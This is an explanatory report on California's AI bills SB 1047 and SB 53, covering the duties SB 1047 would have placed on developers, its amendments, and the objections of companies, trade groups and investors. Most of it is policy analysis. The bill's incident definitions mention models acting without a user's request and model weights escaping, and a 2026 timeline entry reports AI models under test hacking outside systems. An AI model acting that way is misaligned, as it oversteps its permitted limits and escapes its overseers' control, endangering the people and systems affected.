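# California's SB 1047 and SB 53: how AI companies and investors responded to rules on model developers

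## What did SB 1047 require, and what is an upstream AI rule?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills about the risk that a very capable artificial intelligence model causes a disaster or helps someone cause one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have made the developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks, follow a written safety plan and answer in court for failures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices.

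The models in question are general-purpose systems like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model consists of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer adjusts during training by running huge amounts of data through them on specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that adapts a finished model. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model. Others, including Facebook's owner Meta, publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify the model. These models are called open-weight or, more loosely, open-source. Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and few companies can afford to train one.

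In its June analysis of SB 1047, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The opponents it listed were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

### Upstream and downstream rules

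The same AI model can draft letters, write software and explain how an industrial control system works, so a legislature that wants to prevent a disaster has to choose whom to regulate. An upstream rule imposes a legal duty on whoever trains or releases a model, whatever people later use it for. A downstream, or use-based, rule imposes a legal duty or penalty on a particular use of AI, or on the person who deploys or misuses it.

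An attack on the power grid was a common example in 2024, and ABC News mentioned it alongside help with chemical weapons in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Suppose a developer trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software. An attacker pays for access, uses the model to write code that breaks into a utility's control system, and blacks out a region.

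A downstream rule holds the attacker liable, and a prosecutor steps in after an attempted or completed attack. The legislature could also regulate the utility, for instance by requiring it to test any AI tool it installs in its control room. That duty would start before any accident, but it would cover only the utility's own use of AI, and neither rule would place any duty on the developer.

Under an upstream rule, the developer owes the state a duty that starts before anyone tries to use the model in an attack. The developer must find out whether the model can help with such an attack, add safeguards, and perhaps hold the model back. A developer that skips these steps breaks the law even if no attack ever happens.

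California law already offered a third route. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis (2024) cited the section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. After the blackout, the utility could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused the loss. SB 1047 left this law in place and added statutory duties.

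Companies often modify a developer's model for their own products before it reaches the final user. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that if the law relies on upstream duties, the regulator may have no way to intervene directly when such a company makes a model more dangerous. The upstream developer is also unlikely to foresee every risky modification, even if it keeps the weights private. If the law pushes it to forbid all modification, useful changes are lost along with harmful ones. SB 1047 dealt with this by leaving most duties on the original developer and treating a company that did enough fine-tuning as a developer too.

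### Four things an objection can concern

Several opponents of SB 1047 said they were open to regulation and objected only to the bill's approach. Their objection could reflect any of four disagreements.

One question is whether the law regulates the model or its use. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quoted that April, argued that a model's creator cannot guarantee it will be used harmlessly, any more than the developer of a word processor can. He wanted rules for applications in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) took the same position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed a third target, the company. The rules would be triggered by, for example, a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing power, instead of the features of any one model.

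A company can accept that the law should bind developers and still object to when the state can enforce it. In July 2024, the AI company Anthropic wrote to a member of the Assembly asking for a bill that would hold companies responsible for catastrophes they had caused, the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic wanted this instead of pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue or penalise a developer before any harm has happened.

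AI rules also differ in the means they use. A law can prescribe conduct ("test the model before release"), impose liability ("pay if your carelessness hurts someone") or require disclosure ("publish your safety plan"). SB 1047 used all three; SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. Licensing is stricter, because a developer needs official permission. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, gave SB 1047 as an example of "regulatory approval" for models. The Assembly committee denied that the bill created a licensing regime, and the final text supports the committee's view. A developer could file its statement of compliance up to 30 days after first putting a model to use, and no official had to approve the model first.

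The last disagreement is about which level of government should deal with the safety of AI models. In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the federal level was already the right place to do so (CalChamber 2024).

Changing one feature of the bill at a time shows which objection an opponent holds. A federal statute with the same contents as SB 1047 would meet the Chamber's objection about the level of government, but not Howard's objection. A California statute that punished only attackers would meet Howard's objection but not the Chamber's. Many letters combine different kinds of objection. In a coalition letter of 23 August, the trade association CCIA (2024) complained that the bill held developers liable "instead of holding bad actors accountable", which is an objection to both the target and the means.

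A rule that is labeled use-based can also work as an upstream rule. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives the example of an anti-fraud statute that makes model developers jointly liable when someone else uses their model to defraud. The statute looks like a rule about conduct, but in practice it forces developers to change how they build their systems. When classifying a proposal, who has to change what they do matters more than whether its backers call it use-based.

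### Which models the bill covered

The requirements below come from the enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. None of them took effect.

The duties fell on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027 a model could qualify in either of two ways:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.
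- Someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

A model had to meet both the operations test and the cost test. The two thresholds coincide at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, where a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price of computing halves, the same run costs $50 million and is no longer covered, and a run needs 2 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost test. The cost test would therefore have exempted increasingly powerful models as chips got cheaper. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the operations threshold but not the dollar figures, which rose only with inflation. The Assembly committee stressed that this limit protected startups, and said the bill targeted models not yet known to exist.

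A late amendment, in August 2024, added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that the floor protects people who build on open-weight models, because anyone who spends less than that on fine-tuning is not a developer under the bill and has no obligations. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, but the bill's text supports his reading.

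The original developer also had duties concerning "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of its model. The enrolled bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative repeats the same $10 million floor, so read literally, a copy that someone fine-tunes for $50,000 is neither a covered model nor a derivative. That was probably a drafting error, since Calvin presented the floor as relief for the people doing the fine-tuning, not for the company that made the model. It could have mattered in court, because a cheap round of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

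### What a developer had to do

Most of the requirements applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as state hacking groups. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model, and all derivatives under its control. In a shutdown, it had to consider whether stopping suddenly would disrupt critical infrastructure. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, so a developer could still publish a model's weights without building in a remote off switch.

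The central document was the safety and security protocol, SB 1047's name for what SB 53 calls a framework: a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The bill set out what had to be in it. The protocol had to

- specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care
- state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them
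- identify a procedure for testing whether the model, or its derivatives, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- describe how the tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards
- describe the conditions for a full shutdown.

A senior employee had to be responsible for carrying out the protocol. The developer had to review it every year, publish a copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. The developer could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could demand the full version.

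A second set of duties applied after training. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and then take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. These duties also applied to a company that kept a model private and used it to work on its own products.

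The bill's one outright prohibition barred a developer from using or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill did not list forbidden capabilities, so whether the prohibition applied depended on what a court would consider unreasonable.

Reasonable care is the standard of conduct courts use in negligence law to decide whether someone is liable for harm. SB 1047 would have required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Because courts would have compared protocols, weak protocols across the industry would have somewhat lowered the standard for each developer.

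### What counted as a critical harm

The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it
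- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also excluded harm from software in which the model was one component among several, if the model had not contributed materially to what the combined software could do.

In the grid example, a blackout that does $600 million of damage is a critical harm if the model wrote the attack. A blackout does not count if it does only $40 million of damage and injures few people, or if the model only gave the attacker a summary of a manual that anyone could find online. The developer had a duty to guard against critical harms, but the occurrence of one did not prove that it had failed in that duty, since a careful developer could meet every requirement and still have its model used in a disaster.

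### Audits, incident reports, whistleblowers and data centres

The bill required developers to have an independent auditor examine their compliance every year from 1 January 2026, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to write binding rules for these audits, so the first audits could have taken place without them. Developers also had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by their chief technology officer or someone more senior.

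SB 1047 required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that gave them reasonable grounds to believe it had occurred. Safety incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use to cause critical harm. The incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so developers did not have to report ordinary malfunctions.

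The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop an employee from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Employees could report such a risk even if the model fell below the bill's thresholds and the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Developers also had to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who used it a monthly update on the investigation.

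SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that operated large computing clusters, even if they didn't develop AI. Anyone who operated a cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to collect identifying information from customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether they meant to train one. At that capacity, 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days. Banks carry out similar "know your customer" checks. The operator also had to keep its records for seven years and be able to shut off the customer's computing resources.

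### Enforcement, with a worked example

The Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 through civil lawsuits. A resident who lost property in the blackout could not have sued under the bill and would have had to rely on existing law.

The maximum penalty for a developer was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model with $150 million of training compute, that meant up to $15 million for the first violation and up to $45 million for a later one. The maximum did not depend on the company's revenue or the size of the damage.

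These penalties applied only to violations from 1 January 2026 onwards that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Suppose that in March 2026 the developer releases the $150 million model without the safeguards that reasonable care required, and an attacker uses it to wreck a substation. If the court finds that the violation caused the damage, it can impose a penalty of up to $15 million. If the developer instead reports an incident two weeks late and no harm results, it faces no penalty of this kind unless the delay itself created an imminent threat to public safety.

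The $500 million threshold defined the disasters that a developer had to take care to prevent. But once a developer had violated the bill, much smaller harm, such as one wrecked substation, was enough to trigger a penalty.

Developers could owe more in damages than in penalties. The Attorney General could recover monetary damages, which the bill did not cap, as well as punitive damages. For a blackout that did $500 million of damage, a $15 million penalty would be 3% of the damage.

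The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before any harm occurred, because the bill did not require harm or imminent risk for one. Calvin responded to worries about this by saying that existing California law already reserves injunctions for acts that threaten irreparable injury.

### What the August 2024 amendments changed

The version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April had no cost threshold and would have required developers to determine, before training, whether they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model would have a "hazardous capability". That scheme was gone by July. The changes that drew most attention came in August, after objections from the industry, universities and open-source developers. The table compares the text of 3 July, as published in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation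 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the enrolled bill.

| Subject | 3 July 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No Division; Government Operations Agency sets compute thresholds, guidance and audit rules, subject to approval by a nine-member board |
| Compliance filing | Certification to the Division under penalty of perjury | Statement to the Attorney General; no perjury clause |
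| Standard for the developer | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Penalties of 10% and 30% | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations that cause harm or pose an imminent risk |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or at imminent risk; could order shutdown or deletion of a model | No such condition in the bill; no mention of shutdown or deletion |
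| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the Division | Redacted copy to the public and the Attorney General |
| Yearly audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Cyberattack as critical harm | Model gives precise instructions | Model gives precise instructions or conducts the attack |
| Prices | Uniform public price schedule for model access and computing clusters | No such duty |

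The change of standard is the hardest to assess. Under "reasonable assurance", a developer needed grounds for saying its model posed no unreasonable risk, although the July text added that this did not mean certainty. "Reasonable care" concerns whether the developer acted as a reasonable person would have in its place. Calvin described the new wording as the most common standard in tort law and a better fit for models that behave unexpectedly. The new standard would probably have helped a developer that tested thoroughly but still missed something.

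Narrowing the penalties was a more definite concession. Under the July text, the developer of a $150 million model could face a penalty of up to $15 million for filing an incident report two weeks late, even if the delay harmed no one. The same delay would usually carry no such penalty under the enrolled text.

Other amendments made the bill stricter. They moved audits two years earlier, a change that Calvin's overview does not list, and required developers to publish their protocols in redacted form. The definition of a critical cyber harm now clearly covered attacks carried out by a model itself.

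Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeared to be "more about optics than substance". That is too harsh a judgement of the whole package, given what happened to the penalties. He has a better case on universities and open-source developers, which were his main concern. The $10 million floor helped people who adapt other people's models, but anyone who wanted to release the weights of a covered model still had a duty to take care over what others might do with it.

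### Timeline, February 2024 to September 2026

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047. This date and those of the votes below are in FastDemocracy's legislative history of the bill (2024).
- 21 May 2024: The Senate passes it, 32 to 1.
- 15 August 2024: Wiener announces the amendments as the bill clears a key Assembly committee. They enter the text on 19 and 22 August.
- 28 August 2024: The Assembly passes the bill, 48 to 16. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, the senator's press release, gives 49 to 15, which differs from the recorded vote.
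- 29 August 2024: The Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes, 30 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes the bill. In the passage that DWT's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* quotes, he objects that it ignores whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. He then convenes a working group on frontier models.
- 9 July 2025: Wiener turns SB 53 into a transparency bill on the working group's recommendations, as he announces in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.
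- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that it leaves out safety and liability provisions.
- July 2026: AI models under test hack outside systems.
- 9 September 2026: Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the hack involving OpenAI.
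- By 15 September 2026: Newsom has signed bills on independent audits of AI, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. His office calls them the first such standards in the country, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

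## Why did OpenAI, Meta and Google oppose SB 1047?

OpenAI, Meta and Google all argued against SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, for different reasons. OpenAI objected mainly to a state regulating frontier models at all. Meta thought the bill required tests that nobody had yet agreed on and imposed duties that a company could not carry out after publishing a model's weights. Google warned that the bill would make California a bad place to build AI. All three belonged to TechNet, a trade association that wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of its development.

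### OpenAI wanted a federal rule

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The company had at first taken no public position. The Nation (2024) reported that a spokeswoman came out against the bill only a week before the letter.

Kwon supported the bill's aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should be responsible for it. His main example was the risk that a model helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He thought the Department of Commerce, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies should deal with that risk. Commerce includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, at the time, included the new US AI Safety Institute. Kwon wrote that if states competed with these agencies for the few people who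 understand the subject, they would dilute the expertise and weaken national policy.

This argument has some merit, at least for weapons. Judging whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge, some of it secret, and California's Attorney General was unlikely to have much of it. But SB 1047 would have made developers do the testing. The state would have needed enough expertise to read a safety protocol, set rules for auditors and bring a lawsuit. That is still a lot for a state agency, though much less than it would need to run a national weapons-testing programme.

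OpenAI's objection was almost entirely about one of the four disagreements, which level of government should regulate. The company did not reject upstream rules as such, since Kwon asked that "regulation of frontier models be shaped and implemented at the federal level". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone further in May 2023, when he recommended licensing to a Senate committee.

The three federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported were much milder than SB 1047. As he described them, one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third covered education and the workforce. He mentioned no duty to test a model before release. So OpenAI favoured upstream regulation in principle, but the letter did not name a binding federal version that it would accept.

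Kwon left the states a smaller role. They could address deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help to build data centres and power plants. Rules on hiring bias and most rules on deepfakes govern uses of AI, while building power plants is economic policy. A state that followed this advice would have regulated some uses of AI and left regulation of frontier model developers to the federal government.

OpenAI did not keep to that division strictly. That same month it supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have made technology companies label AI-generated content. A labelling duty can fall on the company whose system produces an image, whatever the user does with it, so it is closer to an upstream rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who backed SB 1047, pointed out in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024) that AB 3211 would also have applied well beyond California. He asked whether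 OpenAI would support a federal law with the same contents, which Kwon's letter did not make clear.

Wiener replied within a day that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, though Kwon did name three parts: the safety protocols, enforcement by the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, which would have overseen the state's rules. He objected to all of them because a state would be in charge. He did not argue that the protocols required the wrong things, that the penalties were too high or that reasonable care was the wrong standard. However, his point about scarce experts is an argument against the Board itself, since it would have needed some of them.

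Silicon Republic reported that Wiener also believed OpenAI had acknowledged that the bill could be implemented. Kwon endorsed the bill's goal but did not write that the bill could be implemented. A company can endorse a goal and still think the method is unworkable.

Kwon gave less support for his economic warnings. He wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California, but he gave no estimate and did not say that OpenAI would leave. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, for the claim that companies might leave. Her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, supported that claim with one example, Meta's decision not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe.

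Wiener called this a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. That is a good answer to the threat of moving, but it does not address Lofgren's other prediction, that companies might not release some models in California, as in her European example.

### Meta's objections: missing tests and published weights

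Meta's case was more technical. In June, Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter saying that he shared the senator's goals but that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He argued that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill called for, and that companies and governments were still working out which ones to use. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter.

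This objection is to the bill's means, and it would have applied equally to a federal law passed that summer. Lofgren repeated it in August. Wiener replied that NIST had by then published a detailed draft on managing the risk of misuse, and that the leading developers had already promised to run such tests, both to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. He argued that if legislators waited for the standards to be complete, they would never legislate.

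Both sides had a point, because a company can run a useful test before anyone agrees on what counts as passing. The lack of standards would have mattered most in court, where judges and juries would have had to compare a company's protocol with its competitors' instead of with an official benchmark. A company that did roughly what its competitors did would have been fairly safe legally, but one with an unusual model or release method would have had less guidance.

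Meta released its models this way, and Sherman's other main complaint was the bill's "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". People had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The bill would probably not have covered any of these models, but Meta was worried about their successors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June that the most advanced models of the day used about a tenth of the computing power needed to reach the bill's threshold.

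A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this with the copies other people hold. It therefore cannot meet duties that assume continuing control, and early versions of SB 1047 seemed to contain some. In a letter of 8 May, the software trade association SIIA (2024) and its allies argued that developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into models they gave away and monitor every later use to report incidents.

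The Assembly committee's amendments largely fixed this in June by limiting the shutdown and incident-reporting requirements to copies and modified versions under the developer's own control. But a developer still had to consider, before release, what other people might turn the model into.

The committee supported the bill but explained in its analysis why developers would find it hard to guarantee the safety of modified models. The original developer stayed responsible for modified versions until someone had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, close to a third of the computing power that made a model subject to the bill. Yet OpenAI had told its customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put the original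 training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that whole range of fine-tuning, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible."

The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. A developer could have tested its model by fine-tuning it as an attacker might, then published the weights if the remaining risk was not unreasonable. But if a cheap round of fine-tuning made the model good at attacking power grids, the bill would probably have barred the developer from publishing the weights, while a competitor with an equally capable model might have been free to sell access to it with safeguards in place.

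Wiener told Meta that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", which was true of open-weight models in general but not of a model whose weights would be too dangerous to release. Whether that is a defect in the bill depends on whether such a model should be public. Sherman mostly avoided that question and wrote about feasibility and the small businesses that build on free models.

Meta still opposed the bill in August. Kevin McKinley, a state policy manager at the company, told the Los Angeles Times that month that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals and his description of the bill, but that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix".

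### Google and Microsoft

Google also wrote to legislators, claiming that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup. (The news explainer *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* attributes a similar remark to Meta.) This prediction about business is compatible with any of the four disagreements, since a company could make it if it thought the bill had the wrong target, set the wrong penalties or came from the wrong legislature.

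Google's formal position was also less definite than OpenAI's, whose letter had "OPPOSE" in its subject line. The same explainer lists Google and Meta among the companies against the bill but describes their letters as expressing "concerns". The Assembly committee's list of registered opponents in June included trade associations, such as TechNet, and other business groups, but not Google or any other AI developer.

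Microsoft also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, but one of its lobbyists told The Nation that the company was officially neutral and would prefer a national law. OpenAI similarly preferred national rules, but unlike Microsoft, it asked for the bill to be dropped.

Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters, according to The Markup. Those protections required neither an agreed benchmark nor control over published weights. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, thought the companies were really worried about being held responsible for their products. "Liability is alien to tech," he told the reporters. Meta's fear of answering for what others did with its models fits that explanation, but OpenAI's letter fits it less well because Kwon did not mention liability.

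### The trade associations and downstream misuse

The trade associations made the liability argument at length. TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and others signed a series of letters written by the California Chamber of Commerce. TechNet's members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, but also Anthropic, which was negotiating over the bill, so TechNet's signature is weak evidence of what any one member thought.

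The associations made this argument most fully in their May letter, where they complained that SB 1047 regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". They added that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, since a developer could not foresee every use of a model, let alone block it. In August, NetChoice (2024) and other groups objected in a joint letter that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

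In its 6 September request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) compared a model developer to the designer of a powerful engine. It described a hypothetical law that would make the designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, and would hold the designer "automatically liable" for any harm even if the engine had no defect.

The comparison misdescribes the bill that reached Newsom, which required only reasonable care. The Chamber also asked whether a developer could ever reasonably go ahead if it could not rule out a catastrophe. A developer could, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. The Chamber was right, though, that the original developer had to consider changes made by third parties, such as training the model on weapons data that the developer had deliberately left out.

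Some of the Chamber's criticism was out of date. In September it still objected that data centres would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The Assembly committee had proposed in June to replace that word with "train", and the enrolled bill used "train". The Chamber also complained that critical harms included "automated phishing campaigns", but a phishing campaign could count only if it did damage on the scale of the bill's other critical harms.

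A more serious problem for the coalition is that it had supported a rule on model developers elsewhere. The Chamber told Newsom that many of the coalition's members had backed President Biden's executive order on AI. In its May letter, the coalition said the order required developers of certain high-risk models to notify the federal government when training them and to share their safety test results. The letter even suggested that legislators could consider safety protocols tied to NIST's standards once NIST had finished its work. The associations would apparently accept some regulation of the technology itself if it came from the federal government and carried less liability.

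### Which objections the amendments met

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, which its coalition sent after the August amendments, credited legislators with dropping the penalty of perjury and changing the timing of the duties around training. The table compares the main objections with the final text.

| Objection | What it concerns | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| The bill regulates models instead of uses | Target | Unchanged |
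| A computing threshold is a poor guide to danger | Target | Kept; the state could adjust the operations figure from 2027 |
| Developers answer for versions that others modify | Target and means | Reasonable care replaced reasonable assurance, and expensive fine-tuning made the modifier a developer too; some duty remained |
| Penalties apply before any harm | Timing | Percentage penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; injunctions still possible earlier |
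| False statements could amount to perjury | Means | Removed |
| Agreed safety tests do not exist | Means | Unchanged |
| Data centres must check their customers | Means | Kept |
| A new state agency would write AI safety rules | Level and means | Frontier Model Division removed; an existing agency and a board kept some of its powers |
| The federal government should act instead | Level | Unchanged |

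An earlier concession to the bill's opponents may have backfired on them. The spring versions exempted a developer from most duties if it could show, before training, that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The Chamber called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption, so the full duties then applied to every covered model. Mowshowitz complained that opponents had got rid of a clause whose only effect was to narrow the bill. He was right about the effect, but the exemption was not worth much because no developer could safely claim it.

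No amendment could have satisfied opponents who thought the law should not regulate model development at all. The Chamber told Newsom that there was "no fixing this bill". But legislators could have addressed Meta's worry about shutdowns by redrafting the bill, and Congress could have addressed OpenAI's worry about jurisdiction by passing a similar law.

### Members of Congress and the case for waiting

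The companies drew support from California Democrats in Congress who also opposed the bill. OpenAI cited Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The Chamber quoted Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and feared that developers of open-source models might find it impossible to comply. It cited Lofgren and Ro Khanna, a congressman from Fremont. On 15 August eight of the state's House Democrats, including Lofgren and Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

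Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in her letter of 7 August that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored existing harms such as discrimination and misinformation. She also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer "could pull the plug at any time". The June amendments had already removed that worry for copies a business had downloaded, as Wiener told her. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers with or without SB 1047.

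After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly that they still opposed the bill. Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley, had also signed the letter to Newsom. The two representatives welcomed the new public reporting and supported the whistleblower protections, but they thought the science was too immature for such a restrictive law. Unlike Kwon, they also gave a practical reason for leaving the subject to Congress. If California stopped someone from publishing a dangerous modified model, a person in another state could still publish it, and Californians could download it.

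That is a limited weakness in a state law, because few companies that could spend $100 million on a training run would have wanted to stop doing business in California to escape the bill. The gap was widest for small groups outside the state that modify a published model. A federal law would have had a similar gap for models published abroad.

Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical materials and equipment needed for weapons of mass destruction instead. This makes sense for a biological weapon, since an attacker has to obtain supplies and use a laboratory. It would do little to prevent an attack on a power grid, which requires only computers and a network connection.

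They also deferred to Washington only on AI safety. They reminded the Speaker that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal override, but here they thought the national interest was strong enough for the state to leave the matter to the federal government.

The Markup reported that Wiener told startup founders he had no "confidence the federal government is going to act", and that he recalled opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had also predicted an exodus of companies. He wrote to Lofgren that Congress had passed no major technology law since the days of the floppy disk, apart from the ban on TikTok.

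The Chamber answered that AI was not like privacy or social media, because this time the federal government was already acting. It pointed to the executive order, the companies' voluntary commitments and NIST's draft guidance. None of these was an act of Congress, and a new president could undo the executive order without Congress. Wiener had warned of this because the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

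The Chamber, too, preferred federal rules but was open to state ones. In the same letter of 6 September, it told Newsom that it would support "something similar in California", through an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps one that built on the federal institute's safety standards. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 three weeks later.

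## Why did investors say the law should target misuse instead?

Venture capitalists made the fullest case for punishing people who misuse models instead of regulating model developers. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), presented it in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued both from principle and from what SB 1047 required, but some of its claims about the bill were already wrong when Ramaswamy signed the letter.

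The dispute had started in June, when Y Combinator, a startup incubator that had backed Airbnb and Dropbox, sent two Assembly committee chairs a letter signed by more than 140 founders of AI startups, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). Ramaswamy was replying to Wiener (2024), whose 1 July statement, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused both firms of misdescribing the bill to startup founders.

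### What the investors stood to lose

Venture capital firms pool money from pension funds, endowments and other institutions to buy shares in young companies that may lose money for years. The funds usually last ten to fifteen years, the National Venture Capital Association explained in September in the investors' last appeal to Newsom for a veto (NVCA, 2024). Investors who can't sell quickly have good reason to dislike rules whose effects they can't predict. A16z had more than $35 billion in committed capital and stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open-source models.

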